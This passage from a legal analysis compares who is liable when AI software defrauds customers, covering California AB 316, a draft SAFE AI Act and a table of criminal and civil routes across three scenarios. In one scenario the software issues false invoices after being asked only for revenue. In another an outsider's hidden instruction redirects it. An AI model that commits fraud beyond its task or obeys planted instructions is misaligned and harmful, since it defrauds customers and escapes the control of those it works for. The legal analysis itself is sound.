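California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the argument that Air Canada tried. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend a civil claim by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The law creates no new claim, so the customers would still have to establish negligence or another ground for suing. Defendants can still make other arguments, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

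In variant A, the director would gain little in any case from arguing that the software acted autonomously. In variant B, the company would want to make that argument first, but the law forbids it. In variant C, the company may still argue that the outsider was at fault, because the outsider's fault is separate from the software's autonomy.

A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further than California. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the draft would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways that nobody intended. Such a rule appears to be meant for cases like variant B. It appears not to be meant for variant A, because the model did what the director wanted, and variant C might or might not fit. The draft is not law, and only one Republican supported it in early December 2026.

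### The routes compared

The table lists who would be held responsible under each route, assuming that only software stands between the human and the customers, that the director in variant B knew nothing of the false invoices, and that the company is large enough for the British offence to apply.

| Route | Variant A: fraud ordered | Variant B: only revenue requested | Variant C: hidden instruction |
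|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perpetration | Director | Nobody | Outsider |
| Apparatus doctrine | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ordering or instigating | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Superior responsibility | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Aiding | Anyone who knowingly helped the director | Nobody | Anyone who knowingly helped the outsider |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Company, unless its procedures were reasonable | Probably nobody | Nobody at the company |
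| Civil claims against the company | Company | Company, at least for the money it received | Company, if negligent or if a court extends the employer's rule |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, as the loss is purely financial | Nobody, for the same reason | Nobody, for the same reason |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably nobody | Developer | Possibly the developer |
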